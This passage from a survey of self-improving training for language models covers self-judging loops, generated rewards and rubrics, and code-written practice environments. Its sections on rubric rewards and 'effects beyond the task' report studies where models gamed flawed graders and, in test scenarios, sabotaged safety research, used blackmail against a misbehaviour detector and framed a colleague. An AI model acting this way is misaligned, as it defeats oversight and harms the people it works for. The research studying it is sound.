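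Some of the gain in win rate may come from longer answers. The average answer more than doubled in length, and Yuan and colleagues note that judges tend to rate longer answers more highly. Scores on mathematics and reasoning barely changed, though accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell from 60.3% to 57.7% over the two rounds of self-judgement. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the method mainly helps a model make better use of what it already knows.

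*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) extended self-rewarding by having the model also judge its own judgements and learn from the better ones. After four rounds, its length-corrected win rate was 39.4%, compared with 35.5% for ordinary self-rewarding. However, the model trained on its judgements only in the first two rounds. A judge-based loop did less well in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024). One Llama model's win rate rose from 20.3% to 21.8% in the second round and then fell to 16.9% in the third, possibly because every round reused the same requests.

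### The generation–verification gap

A model can learn from its own grades only if it is better at recognising good answers than at producing them. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, define this advantage as the generation–verification gap. In its simplest form, the model writes many answers, judges them and discards those it rejects:

gap = accuracy of the answers it keeps − accuracy of all its answers

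If 60% of a model's answers are right, and 70% of those it keeps are right, the gap is 10 percentage points. A model that rejects answers at random has a gap of zero. The definition also covers majority voting, which filters out answers that don't match the majority. In the example with eight attempts, the vote cuts accuracy on that question from 3/8 to zero, so the gap is negative.

The gap varies widely between tasks. Song and colleagues sampled 128 answers to each question from models in the Qwen, Llama and Yi families. A model that doesn't know a fact has little else to check its answer against, and on factual questions the gap was below one point at every size they report, even for a 72-billion-parameter model that answered 41% of the questions correctly.

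Sudoku should suit self-grading much better, because checking a completed grid is far easier than filling one in. On four-by-four puzzles, Qwen2-72B solved only 9%, but about 26% of the answers it kept after grading them were right. Models with 7 billion parameters or fewer gained nothing on sudoku. They did gain on school maths, perhaps because their pretraining data contained many examples of checking maths and few of checking sudoku. A task that is easy to check in principle may still be hard for a particular model to check.

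With some judging methods, larger models closed a larger share of the distance to perfect accuracy. But the models date from 2023 and 2024, so the size at which a gap appears has probably changed.

The gap also shrinks with training. When Song and colleagues repeatedly trained models on the school maths answers they had kept, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for models from 7 to 72 billion parameters. The models' answers also became less varied. Their accuracy on a single attempt rose, but the share of questions they solved at least once in many attempts fell. Training makes a rare correct answer even rarer if the model's own check rejects it.

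Better solvers can close the gap in another way. Song and colleagues had models judge other models' answers and found that a stronger judge widened the gap, while a stronger solver narrowed it because its mistakes were harder to spot. A fixed judge should therefore become less useful as the solver improves. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists the closing gap as one of several competing explanations for why self-training runs peak and then decline.

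Combining different checks can widen the gap. When Song and colleagues kept only answers that passed all three of their checks, the gap for Qwen2-72B on maths was 3.7 points, compared with 2.5 for the best single check. Each check caught some errors that the others missed.

### G-Zero: hints instead of a judge

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *G-Zero*, use no fixed judge, which avoids the limit that such a judge would place on training. Their system trains a proposer and a solver. The proposer writes a request, such as one for a difficult email, and a short hint about how to answer it well. The solver answers once without the hint and once with it, and DPO then trains the solver to prefer the answer written with the hint. The aim is for the solver to write such answers without hints.

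The proposer's reward measures how much the hint changes the solver's view of its first answer:

δ = average over tokens of [log *P*(token without the hint) − log *P*(token with the hint)]

A token with a probability of 0.5 without the hint and 0.4 with it contributes log(0.5/0.4), or about 0.22. A request that the solver already handles well should give a small δ, because the hint adds nothing. A useless hint should also give a small δ. Penalties discourage long hints and repeated questions.

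But a high δ doesn't show that a hint improved the answer. A misleading hint can also make the first answer look unlikely, and nothing in the loop checks that the second answer is better. The mathematical guarantee in *G-Zero* applies only if few of the preferences are wrong. The system keeps only the half of the pairs with the lowest δ, partly to exclude hints that give the answer away. In a test on Qwen3-8B-Base, training on this half raised the average score from 34.0 to 35.0. Training on the other half left the score almost unchanged, even though high-δ hints earn the proposer its highest rewards.

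The overall gains were small. After two rounds, the average over seven measures of chat, instruction following and maths rose from 34.0 to 35.4 for Qwen3-8B-Base and from 42.8 to 43.9 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The Llama model's win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 24.1% to 27.9%, but the Qwen model's fell slightly. Most of the Qwen model's gain came in competition maths, although maths made up only about a tenth of the training pairs.

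### J-Zero: training the judge as well

*J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) keeps the judge but trains it alongside the proposer and solver. In each round, the proposer gets a higher reward for requests on which the solver scores badly, and is penalised for repetition. The solver then practises on the requests where its scores vary most, and learns to score higher on them.

The judge can't usefully learn from its own scores, since that would reinforce its mistakes. Chu and colleagues instead build pairs of answers in which one should be better because of how the system produced it:

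- **Solver against proposer:** both models answer the same request, and the solver's answer counts as better, because only the solver trains on answering.
- **Divided against direct:** the proposer splits a request into three to five smaller tasks, the solver completes each, and the proposer combines the results. The combined answer counts as better than the one the solver writes in a single attempt.

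Chu and colleagues checked these assumptions by asking Claude Opus 4.8 to choose the better answer in each pair. The solver beat the proposer in 88% of pairs in the first round, but in only about 66% later, as the requests became harder for both. Dividing the request made answers worse at first. The combined answer won only 21% of comparisons in the first round and fewer than half until the fourth, but its win rate then rose to between 70% and 80%. Since training used equal numbers of both kinds of pair, only about 55% of the judge's labels were right in the first round, ignoring ties. The labels became more reliable once the solver could handle the smaller tasks.

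The system improved through all ten rounds that Chu and colleagues ran, whereas R-Zero and G-Zero peaked after two rounds in their tests. The table shows each method's best round with Qwen3-4B-Base, chosen on these same benchmarks. Other language models judged the open-ended answers.

| System | Tasks with checkable answers | Open-ended tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 44.9 | 9.6 |
| G-Zero | 47.4 | 10.9 |
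| R-Zero | 49.6 | 12.7 |
| J-Zero with a fixed judge | 52.7 | 16.4 |
| J-Zero | 54.4 | 20.8 |

Chu and colleagues credit the sustained improvement to training the judge. The version with a fixed judge improved about as much as the one with a trained judge for about three rounds and then levelled off, as expected from the gap argument. It still achieved more than 80% of the gain on checkable tasks and 60% on open-ended ones. Much of J-Zero's lead over the other systems therefore comes from starting with a good judge.

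That judge is also the main reason to qualify the paper's claim of "zero data". It starts as Skywork-Reward-V2, an 8-billion-parameter reward model that other researchers had trained on preferences between answers. During J-Zero's training, the judge's accuracy on a separate test of judging rose only from 92.6% to 94.0%. It improved more, from 85.1% to 89.9%, on pairs where the better answer was written in a plainer style than the worse one. On such pairs, a solver could most easily hack the reward with polished but poor answers.

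J-Zero did almost as well overall with a smaller judge of 3 billion parameters, and when the judges were kept fixed, the smaller one produced better open-ended results than the larger one. Judge size is therefore a poor guide to how far a solver can improve. The overall average rose by only about one point when the proposer and solver started from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, compared with ten when they started from Qwen3-4B-Base.

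### Making open-ended work checkable

Another approach is to turn an open-ended task into a game with a known answer. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 describes one such system, SpyRL, in *走出数学与代码，大模型还能自我进化吗？* (2026). Several language-model players summarize the same document, but one of them, the spy, sees a version with key passages hidden. The players then read all the summaries and vote on who the spy was. The system chose the spy, so it can check these votes exactly. Players also receive higher rewards for their summaries when fewer votes name them as the spy, which encourages complete and coherent writing.

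In a blind test of creative writing, ten doctoral students preferred SpyRL's stories to the base model's in 80% of comparisons on one set of prompts, and to R-Zero's in 78.5%. Human preferences are stronger evidence here than another model's scores. But the game still relies partly on model judgement. Whether a player identified the spy can be verified, but the reward for the writing depends on what the other players found suspicious.

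## Models that write reward functions and rubrics

The judges in the previous section, including the one that J-Zero trains alongside its solver, relied on scoring criteria that people had written or on examples of human preferences. A model can also write the scoring rule. This first worked well in robotics, where a simulator can check whether a rule produces the intended behaviour.

### Eureka: reward functions for robots

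A robot hand that earns a reward only for turning an object to exactly the right angle will learn almost nothing at first, because nearly every early attempt fails. Engineers therefore write reward functions that give partial credit for progress, usually by trial and error. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, handed this work to GPT-4. Their system repeats four steps:

1. GPT-4 reads the simulator's source code and a description of the task, and writes 16 candidate reward programs.
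2. A reinforcement learning algorithm uses each program to train a policy, the network that controls the robot.
3. A fitness function, which people supply, measures how well each policy performs the task.
4. GPT-4 receives the best program, with a log of how each term in the reward changed during training, and writes 16 revisions.

Repeating this process for five rounds, with five restarts, produced up to 400 candidate reward functions per task. In one published example, the first reward function for turning an object added the distance between the object and the nearest fingertip, so the reward increased as the fingers moved away. A later version used exp(−10 × distance) instead, which is highest when a finger touches the object, and added a penalty for spinning the object too fast.

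Ma and colleagues compared Eureka's rewards with those written by the researchers who designed the tasks. Eureka's did as well or better on 24 of 29 simulated tasks (83%), and the average improvement was 52%. GPT-4's first drafts were worse than the human rewards and surpassed them only after revision. When GPT-4 saw only the fitness scores instead of the log, its average result on the nine tasks tested fell by 29%.

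The search depends on the fitness function, which may poorly describe what people want. For a humanoid robot learning to run, Ma and colleagues replaced the automatic log with a person's written comments on the robot's movement. Twenty people then compared videos of the results, and a large majority preferred the robot trained with the comments, which ran more slowly but more safely and steadily. GPT-4 had already written a good reward for the stated goal, but that goal left out safety and steadiness.

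### Designing what the learner observes

Eureka's policies received a fixed set of observations. Jaswal, Baghel and Chopra (2026), in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models*, had Claude Sonnet 4.6 design the observations as well as the reward function. Claude writes one program that turns the simulator's raw state into the learner's observations and another that computes the reward from the same state.

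Their system, LIMEN, improves these pairs of programs by evolutionary search. An archive keeps the best pair for each combination of observation size and reward complexity, so the search does not converge on one design too early. In each of 30 iterations, Claude modifies a pair from the archive, with the best programs and recent failures for reference. The system trains new learners with the modified pair and records how often they succeed. On the puzzles, it first removes the worst designs with a short trial run.

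The table shows success rates on three of the five tasks, averaged over ten new training runs with the best design from each search.

| Task | Claude designs both | Observations only | Reward only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put one object beside another | 99% | 99% | 19% | 9% |
| Four-room puzzle | 85% | 33% | 1% | 7% |
| Robot arm follows a moving target | 45% | 0% | 70% | 0% |

In the puzzles, the standard observation is a grid of the 49 squares around the learner, which does not directly show how the objects relate to each other. Claude's observations added the distances and directions between objects, and the best free square beside the target. Without that information, even a detailed reward helped little. The robot arm, by contrast, had adequate raw observations but learned nothing when it was rewarded only for complete success. Designing both the observations and the reward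 worked less well for the arm than designing only the reward. Jaswal and colleagues suspect that the new observations were too complicated.

The search was also unreliable on the hardest puzzle. Of five searches, two found designs that succeeded 76% and 69% of the time, while the other three never reached 10%. The 85% in the table comes from training longer with the best of these designs. On the arm task, the chosen design fell from 67% during the search to 45% in the new runs, probably in part because picking the best of 30 noisy results favours lucky ones. Revision still clearly helped, since thirty designs that Claude wrote without feedback averaged 0.8% on the four-room puzzle and 11% on the arm task.

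Like Eureka, LIMEN must be given a measure of whether the finished behaviour succeeds. People decided that the arm's average error must stay below two centimetres, and Claude worked out how to teach the arm to do that. Models are often good at writing a reward for a given goal, but neither experiment tests whether they can choose the goal.

### Rubrics for open-ended work

A simulator can't measure whether an answer to a health question is good. For such work, developers often use a rubric, a list of criteria that a judging model checks one by one. With a simple yes or no for each criterion, the reward is

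reward = total weight of the criteria met ÷ total weight of all criteria

When a model writes a rubric, there is usually no separate fitness function to check whether the rubric is good, so it serves as both the training signal and the working definition of a good answer.

*Bootstrapping Post-training Signals for Open-ended Tasks* (Huang, Chou and colleagues, 2026; not the R-Zero team) describes POP, a system that uses one model for every step. The model reads a passage from a collection of documents, such as medical articles, and writes a request and a reference answer. It then answers the request 32 times without seeing the passage. Given the passage and a sample of the answers, it writes up to five weighted criteria, copying the correct facts from the passage where they apply. It scores every answer 0, 1 or 2 on each criterion, and DPO trains it to prefer the highest-scoring answer to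 the lowest-scoring one.

The passage gives the grader information that the solver lacks, which should widen the generation–verification gap. POP also discards pairs of answers that differ in length by more than 100 words, so the model does not simply learn to write longer answers.

The table compares POP with ordinary training on the reference answers, for the base and instruction-trained versions of Qwen2.5-7B.

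| Test | Version | Before training | Reference answers | POP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health questions | base | 26.7 | 25.9 | 29.6 |
| Health questions | instruct | 40.4 | 39.4 | 41.1 |
| Creative writing | base | 42.3 | 41.9 | 44.3 |
| Creative writing | instruct | 59.8 | 58.3 | 62.6 |
| Following exact instructions | base | 31.8 | 37.5 | 36.7 |
| Following exact instructions | instruct | 70.3 | 70.4 | 72.3 |
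| General requests | base | 12.3 | 13.7 | 16.2 |
| General requests | instruct | 50.1 | 45.9 | 53.8 |

POP improved every score by between one and five points. The rubrics may have contributed little to these gains. On health questions, the base model did only slightly worse when it skipped the rubric and gave each answer a single mark out of ten while still seeing the passage. The model generated its training data only once, so the results do not show whether the gains would continue. *SCOPE* (2026) also has a model judge its own work against rubrics, but trains the proposer and solver together.

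Huang and colleagues checked the model's grades on health questions against those of GPT-4o-mini, which wrote its own rubrics for the same answers. The two rankings agreed only weakly, with a correlation of 0.34. But POP trains only on the best and worst answers to each request, and GPT-4o-mini ranked those two in the same order as the model 85% of the time. The model also graded its own work more generously than GPT-4o-mini did, giving an average of 1.23 out of 2 compared with 0.95 when both used the same rubric.

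People still chose the three kinds of task, picked a suitable collection of documents for each, and wrote the prompts. Huang and colleagues suggest that a later version could let the model choose tasks to suit the documents.

### How a plausible rubric goes wrong

*RubricArmor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a rubric that looks reasonable but rewards a bad answer. A model is asked about the capital of France. It answers that the capital is Paris, and adds that Paris is in Asia. A rubric written by another model checks only whether the answer names Paris, so this answer gets full marks. A fully correct answer would get the same score, so training doesn't discourage the error.

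Here the judge applied the rubric correctly, but the rubric was incomplete. Judges also misapply rubrics. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated the two problems. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific questions with automatically generated rubrics, then had three stronger models grade the answers against the same rubrics.

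When GPT-4o-mini was the judge during medical training, the reward rose steeply, but much of the gain was false. Of the criteria that GPT-4o-mini newly counted as met, the share that all three stronger judges rejected grew from 39% to 65%. With a better judge, GPT-OSS-120B, that share stayed between 15% and 21%. A common mistake by GPT-4o-mini was to accept an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion. These results make POP's 85% agreement with GPT-4o-mini weaker evidence that its training pairs were right.

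The better judge did not correct for what the rubrics left out. After medical training with GPT-OSS-120B, the three strong judges preferred the trained model's answers on 86% of prompts when they used the rubrics. Without the rubrics, they preferred the untrained model's answers on 78%. On a seven-point scale, completeness had risen by about one point, but factual correctness had fallen by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.9. This is probably because about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, while less than 9% depended on avoiding errors or other faults. Listing the facts an answer should contain is easier than listing all the ways it could mislead. Mahmoud and colleagues note that this evidence is correlational, and they trained only once in each setting.

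The same model's score on HealthBench, a medical test that also uses rubrics, was still rising when training ended. A model can therefore score higher on such a test while giving answers that strong judges consider worse overall. POP's gain on health questions was measured on a sample of HealthBench, so it also calls for caution, although POP's limit on length differences may reduce the problem.

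In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted known flaws in a judge to study how a model exploits them. In one version, the judge gave a bonus to answers that praised themselves. Qwen3-4B learned to praise its own answers, and its HealthBench score fell from 42.8 before training to 36.1. Training without the bonus raised the score to 47.4. The model learned to exploit the planted flaw in six of the eight settings. In the other two, the rewarded behaviour was probably too rare for the model to discover it in time.

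In ordinary training, nobody knows the flaws in advance. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) looks for them by grading the same answers with the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family. If the training judge's scores rise while the stronger judge's fall, the model is probably learning to exploit flaws in the training judge. A fixed bias would not explain the divergence, because it would shift all of the training judge's scores by the same amount.

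Yang and colleagues instead try to repair rubrics before training starts. In their system, one model writes a bad answer that still meets every criterion. After a separate judge confirms the fault, another model revises the rubric to catch it. When comparing two answers, rubrics revised for up to seven rounds agreed with the test's preferred answer 77% of the time, compared with 70% for rubrics written in one attempt. The figure was only 73% when the first model wrote ordinary answers instead of deliberately exploiting the rubric. Models can thus find many of the gaps in their own rubrics, but not all of them.

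### Effects beyond the task

A designer's mistake in a grader can also change how a model behaves outside that task, if the model learns to exploit it. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) describes a November 2025 study in which MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained models on coding tasks with graders that were easy to cheat. The models learned to cheat, and then in other settings they also sabotaged safety research, cooperated with malicious actors and reasoned about harmful goals.

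Jose and Stastny reproduced the main result with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They used 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests and described possible cheats in the prompt, such as ending the program before the tests ran. They then tested whether the model would misbehave in unrelated situations. In one, it could use blackmail to stop a company from installing a system that would detect misbehaviour. In another, it could gain influence by framing a human colleague for breaking financial rules. Misbehaviour increased as the model learned to cheat, but did not increase in runs where it never learned to cheat.

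These experiments made cheating unusually easy, and when the tests were wrong, cheating was often the only way to earn a reward. They don't show how much harm an occasional faulty grader would do among thousands of sound ones. They still make grader quality a safety concern, especially if models come to write more graders than people can check.

One remedy is to tell the model during training that exploiting the grader is acceptable in this case. According to Jose and Stastny, this was the most reliable remedy MacDiarmid and colleagues tried. In Jose and Stastny's own experiment, it reduced misbehaviour to about the level of models that had never learned to cheat, but they cite another replication that found no measurable benefit.

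Teaching the same idea in advance did not work. Jose and Stastny first trained the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws. The model came to describe reward hacking favourably, even when challenged. But after it learned to cheat, its average misbehaviour score was higher than that of models that had never seen the documents.

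## Reasoning environments written as programs

Absolute Zero avoided votes and judges by running code, but each program and input it wrote made only a single task. A model gets far more from its effort if it writes a program that produces the tasks. A program for practising sorting, for example, does four things:

1. It draws a list of random numbers, whose length depends on a difficulty setting.
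2. It sorts them with an ordinary sorting routine to get the reference answer.
3. It puts the list into a prompt that asks the solver to sort it.
4. It reads the solver's reply and compares it with the reference answer.

The solver must sort each list in text, without running code. The program can generate an unlimited number of problems, and longer lists make them harder. Researchers who build such programs call the whole setup, including the grader, an environment.

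### Problems that are easier to set than to solve

Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Learning to Build the Environment* that a model can keep learning from its own environments only if they have "solve–verify asymmetry", meaning that writing the program or checking an answer is easier than solving the problems.

The asymmetry takes two forms. Some tasks are easy to solve with code but hard to reason through in text. A model may write a correct routine to find the shortest route through a network, yet make mistakes when it works through a large network step by step. Other problems are hard to solve but easy to check, and a program can create these by choosing the answer first and building the problem around it.

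Suppose a program picks 7, 12 and 23, mixes in four other numbers, and gives the solver the list 5, 7, 11, 12, 16, 23, 31 with the task of finding numbers in it that add up to 42. The program needs no method for solving this puzzle, because it started from a solution. To check a reply, it adds up the numbers and makes sure that each is on the list and appears no more often than it does there. Without the limit on repeats, a solver could answer with six sevens. The grader has to test the sum instead of looking for the planted answer, because other replies, such as 11 and 31, are also right.

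In Shi and colleagues' published example, every number lies between 1 and 50, which makes the puzzle easier than the count of possible selections suggests. Seven numbers allow only 127 selections and 20 allow more than a million, but the selections from 20 such numbers share only about 500 possible totals, so a typical total has many solutions. Larger numbers would make solutions rarer.

*RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) creates other kinds of problem by starting from an answer. In one, the program draws a route that visits every point in a network once, then adds random links, and the solver has to find such a route. In another, the program makes up a function and differentiates it, and the solver has to find a function with that derivative. The grader only has to differentiate the reply, which is much easier than integrating.

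Solve–verify asymmetry should last longer than the generation–verification gap that Song and colleagues measured, because a finished program does not change as the solver trains. When the solver catches up, the trainer can raise the program's difficulty setting.

### Hand-written environments with adaptive difficulty

Zeng and colleagues wrote 400 environments by hand, drawing on programming competitions, logic puzzles and mathematics. Each starts at its easiest level. Once at least 90% of the solver's attempts at the hardest level so far are correct, the system adds a harder one. Problems come from the four hardest levels reached, so easy ones gradually drop out.

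They compared this rule with fixed difficulty ranges, using sorting and multiplication. With an easy range, learning stopped once the solver had mastered it. With a wide range, most problems were unsuitable at any given time and learning was slow. No single range would suit a large collection of environments, because after 400 steps of training on 256 of them, the hardest level reached varied from 0 to 12 across environments.

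Zeng and colleagues trained models on 1, 4, 16 or 256 environments and tested them on 50 others. Training on more environments improved results for all four models, even though a single environment can generate unlimited problems.

The main test used a model with 1.5 billion parameters that had already trained for over 20,000 GPU hours, on about 136,000 problems, until it stopped improving. Training it for another 1,100 GPU hours on the 400 environments raised its average on six reasoning benchmarks by 3.4 points. Continuing with the original problems for 3,600 GPU hours raised it by only 0.5 points.

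Zeng and colleagues also tried having frontier models write the environments, but could not maintain quality without human help. The prompts were sometimes ambiguous, and the graders did not reliably handle the variety of answers. The models also struggled to design problems that are easier to check than to solve.

### EvoEnv: the solver writes its own environments

Shi and colleagues gave this job to the model being trained. Their system, EvoEnv, starts from ten environments that people wrote or adapted from programming competitions. One is a planted subset-sum puzzle, so the model did not have to discover the idea of planting an answer.

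One set of weights serves as both proposer and solver. In the 4-billion-parameter run whose settings Shi and colleagues list in full, the proposer writes 128 candidate programs at each training step, with existing environments as examples. A candidate then has to pass four kinds of check:

1. **Mechanical tests.** The program must run, give the same problem when restarted with the same random seed, and give different problems for different seeds and difficulty settings. Its grader must accept the reference answer and reject altered or badly formatted ones.
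2. **Self-review.** The model reads the code alongside a sample problem and answer, and looks for mistakes. It does this three times, and a single objection is enough to reject the program.
3. **Difficulty.** The solver attempts eight fresh problems, once each. The system rejects the program if all eight attempts pass or all eight fail.
4. **Novelty.** A small separate model measures how closely the program's wording and code resemble those of earlier environments, and the system rejects near copies.

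The solver trains on problems from the programs that survive. After five passes, an environment leaves training and can become an example for the proposer, though the original ten environments always make up at least a fifth of the pool.

The proposer receives a higher reward for programs that pass the mechanical tests, differ from earlier ones and have a pass rate near 30%. The self-review does not affect this reward. If it did, the proposer could learn to write programs that look correct to the reviewer, much as solvers learned to exploit the flawed judges in rubric training.

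The self-review is needed because a program can run without errors and still compute the wrong thing. For example, it might use a shortcut that usually finds the best solution but sometimes misses it. Shi and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 79 programs that had passed every mechanical test, and it found bugs in 35. One review by the 4-billion-parameter model caught only about a third of the faulty programs, while three reviews with the any-objection rule caught 88%.

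Even so, GPT-5.4 judged 4 of the 44 programs that survived the three reviews to be faulty. Shi and colleagues expect the difficulty check to stop such programs, but it won't reliably do so. If a program's reference answers are wrong in only some cases, the solver will pass some problems and fail others, and the check accepts programs with such mixed results.

Over 100 steps with Qwen3-4B-Instruct, EvoEnv accepted 840 new environments, and the share of candidates that passed validation rose from 42% to 63%. The solver's average training score fell from 0.88 to 0.61 as the problems became harder. Its accuracy on 50 of Zeng and colleagues' environments, which it had not trained on, rose from 72% to 80%. However, about two thirds of the new environments involved number theory.

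### How much EvoEnv improved its models

The table shows average scores on eight tests of competition maths, science and programming. The alternatives are R-Zero, ordinary training on DAPO's public set of 17,000 maths problems, and training on Zeng and colleagues' hand-written environments.

| Model | Untrained | R-Zero | Public maths problems | RLVE | EvoEnv |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 49.2 | 47.8 | 45.8 | 50.3 | 53.1 |
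| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 72.4 | 71.8 | 64.8 | 69.2 | 74.8 |
| Nemotron-Cascade-8B | 71.0 | 69.0 | 63.8 | 69.5 | 73.2 |

The result for Qwen3-4B-Thinking is the most interesting because this model had already received extensive training in reasoning. EvoEnv raised its average by 2.4 points, while every alternative lowered it. Shi and colleagues conclude that a fixed set of tasks stops being useful once a model is strong, and that new environments can keep improving it.

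The gain is less certain than the average suggests. The Thinking model gained an average of 1.5 points on the five tests that Shi and colleagues ran 16 times each, and 3.9 points on the three they ran only once. One of those three is a 40-question maths test on which the model went from 39 right answers to 40. The Thinking model's scores on two of the competitions did not improve, and Nemotron's programming score fell from 64.3 to 62.8.

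Fixed environments also did better in another group's experiments. *SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used RLVE as a baseline for its own system, which trains a proposer to build environments. In 400 steps, RLVE raised the average score of each of the three models tested. Qwen3-8B, another model that reasons at length before answering, gained about four points. The largest model, with 30 billion parameters, gained 2.8 points overall, but only because it improved on generated puzzles. Its scores on competition maths, science and programming all fell. A fixed collection may therefore help or harm a strong model, depending on the model, the training and the choice of tests.

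Shi and colleagues also retrained the Thinking model with parts of the proposer's reward missing. On seven of the tests, the full system gained 2.4 points. The gain fell to 0.5 without the reward for validity and suitable difficulty, and to 0.6 without the reward for novelty. Both parts seem to matter, though differences of two points from single training runs are weak evidence. These experiments did not remove the self-review, so its contribution is unknown.

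### Does it help that the grader is code?

EvoEnv differs from R-Zero in many ways, so its higher scores don't show which difference was responsible. *RESYN* (He, Weir and colleagues, 2026) tested the grader separately. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was given about 100 keywords, such as "graph coloring" and "time scheduling", and wrote eight environments for each. Claude also judged the results and revised those that failed. The system then discarded environments in which a higher difficulty setting did not make the problems harder for Claude. About half of the environments, 418, remained.

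He et al. trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in three ways. In the first, Claude wrote a program that checked each reply. In the second, Claude wrote code to compute a reference answer, and the grader compared the reply with it. In the third, Claude worked out the reference answer in text. The table shows accuracy on two collections of reasoning tasks.

| Source of the reward | Big-Bench Hard | Big-Bench Extra Hard |
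|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 65.9 | 11.2 |
| Program that checks the reply | 75.2 | 14.6 |
| Answer computed by code | 74.9 | 14.2 |
| Answer worked out in text | 68.8 | 14.3 |

On Big-Bench Hard, code that checked a reply and code that computed the answer did almost equally well, and both did much better than answers worked out in text. The benefit therefore probably came from Claude making fewer mistakes in code than in text. On the harder collection, all three methods scored about the same. Those scores are hard to interpret, because always giving the most common answer to each type of task would score 13.1.

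The gain on Big-Bench Hard also needs qualification. He and colleagues drew some of their keywords from its problems, so the training topics overlapped with the test. When the prompt included three worked examples, the trained model's lead over the untrained one shrank from 9.3 points to 2.8. Much of what the model learned in training may have been how to approach such questions, which a few examples can also teach.

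### Dividing the work between people and models

People and models can also share the work within one environment. *SCALER* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) started from 4,973 programming-contest problems whose statements and solutions people had already written. The language model GLM-4.6 wrote only the code that generates new inputs. To check this code, the system ran several human solutions on the same inputs and required their outputs to match. This process produced 2,739 environments.

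| System | Who devised the problems | Who wrote the code |
|---|---|---|
| RLVE | people | people |
| SCALER | people | GLM-4.6 for new inputs, people for the solutions |
| ReSyn | Claude, from a list of keywords | Claude |
| EvoEnv | the model in training, from ten examples by people | the model in training |

Xu and colleagues compared their partly automated environments with RLVE's hand-written ones by training two small Qwen3 base models on each set. Their environments gave a higher average score on five benchmarks, by 2.4 points for the smaller model and 0.7 for the larger. This suggests that partly automated environments can match hand-written ones, at least for small models. ReSyn and EvoEnv automate more of the process, but people still designed the format, the checks and the starting examples or keywords.

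### Whether practice on puzzles carries over

Training a language model to sort numbers is worthwhile only if it improves the model's other abilities, since the environment already contains a program that sorts them perfectly. Zeng and colleagues compare this training to teaching a pupil long multiplication when calculators exist.

The hardest part of testing whether puzzle training improves other abilities is keeping tasks that use those abilities out of the training. In *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026) point out that one well-known study of puzzle training also included maths problems. They instead trained a 7-billion-parameter model on four kinds of logic puzzle and no maths, then gave it 100 olympiad-level maths problems with 32 attempts at each. The model's earlier training had included maths, so the puzzles could only help it use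 maths it had already learned.

Before the puzzle training, the model solved 16% of the problems at least once. Imitating a stronger model's puzzle solutions raised this to 23%, and reinforcement learning on the puzzles raised it to 29%. Ordinary reinforcement learning had made the model much less likely to try out a guess or abandon a failing approach. When Maniparambil and colleagues added a reward for unusual correct solutions, these habits returned and the share of problems solved reached 36%.

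This is good evidence that training on puzzles can improve a model's maths, but about a third of the gain came from copying a stronger model, which would not be available in a closed loop.

How the puzzles are combined also affects what carries over from training. *Verifiable Environments Are LEGO Bricks* (Xiang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) joins environments so that the output of one becomes the input of the next. The solver may have to work through a chain of up to 12 steps, or put shuffled steps in an order that gives a stated result. The grader still works because the computer can run each step in turn.

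Training a 14-billion-parameter model on 300 separate environments raised its average on six benchmarks from 48.2 to 48.8. The same amount of training on combinations of them raised it to 51.3. Training on combinations also improved performance on tasks that look unlike puzzles. Scores rose from 70.6 to 74.6 for following exact instructions and from 32.5 to 36.0 for answering questions about long documents. Keeping track of many intermediate results may help with all these tasks. On Qwen3-14B, a stronger model, separate environments added 1.3 points and combinations added 2.3.

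Training in one area can also harm performance in another. The survey *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026) describes experiments in which training only on maths improved results on logic puzzles by about 13% but lowered coding results by about 3%. These results and the losses of the 30-billion-parameter model on RLVE suggest that designers need to test abilities outside the training set.

### Which abilities can be taught this way

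Problems that are easy to code but hard to reason through depend on barring the solver from running programs. A model with a Python interpreter could write the same sorting routine as the proposer, which would largely remove the difficulty. Planted problems are more robust because some remain hard even for a computer, but a solver with an interpreter could still find small ones easy, including the subset-sum puzzles with numbers up to 50.

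The idea extends beyond puzzles to problems that are easier in one direction than the other. In *CoEvo* (2026), the proposer starts from a known cause and works out its effects, while the solver sees only the effects and must identify the cause. A rule-based program checks every step of the solver's reasoning. *PhysEvolve* (2026) has the model write simulations of small physical worlds, then runs them to get the answers. Both approaches need rules that a program can apply, and a simulation with the wrong physics would consistently teach wrong answers.

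Open-ended work is often no easier to check than to do. Checking a business strategy, for instance, may be as hard as devising one. Shi and colleagues limit their claims to tasks that a short program can produce and grade. They exclude open-ended judgement, human preferences, long physical simulations and interactive tool use, although simulated applications can make some tool use checkable.

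## Simulated software for training agents

Much of the work people want from agents, such as rebooking a flight or correcting an invoice, happens in software that stores records between actions, unlike a program that generates sorting problems. Each action changes those records, which affects what later actions can do.

Training on real services is rarely practical. Many have no public API, and reinforcement learning needs thousands of attempts that start from the same state. People can build replicas, but these are expensive. A language model can also simulate the software by making up a reply to each action, but its replies may contradict each other, and every step requires a model call. A model can instead write the software once, as code with a database behind it.

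### Agent World Model, from scenario to grade

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, used GPT-5 to build 1,000 environments this way. Apart from the prompts, people supplied only the names of 100 popular websites. The pipeline, Agent World Model, has five stages:

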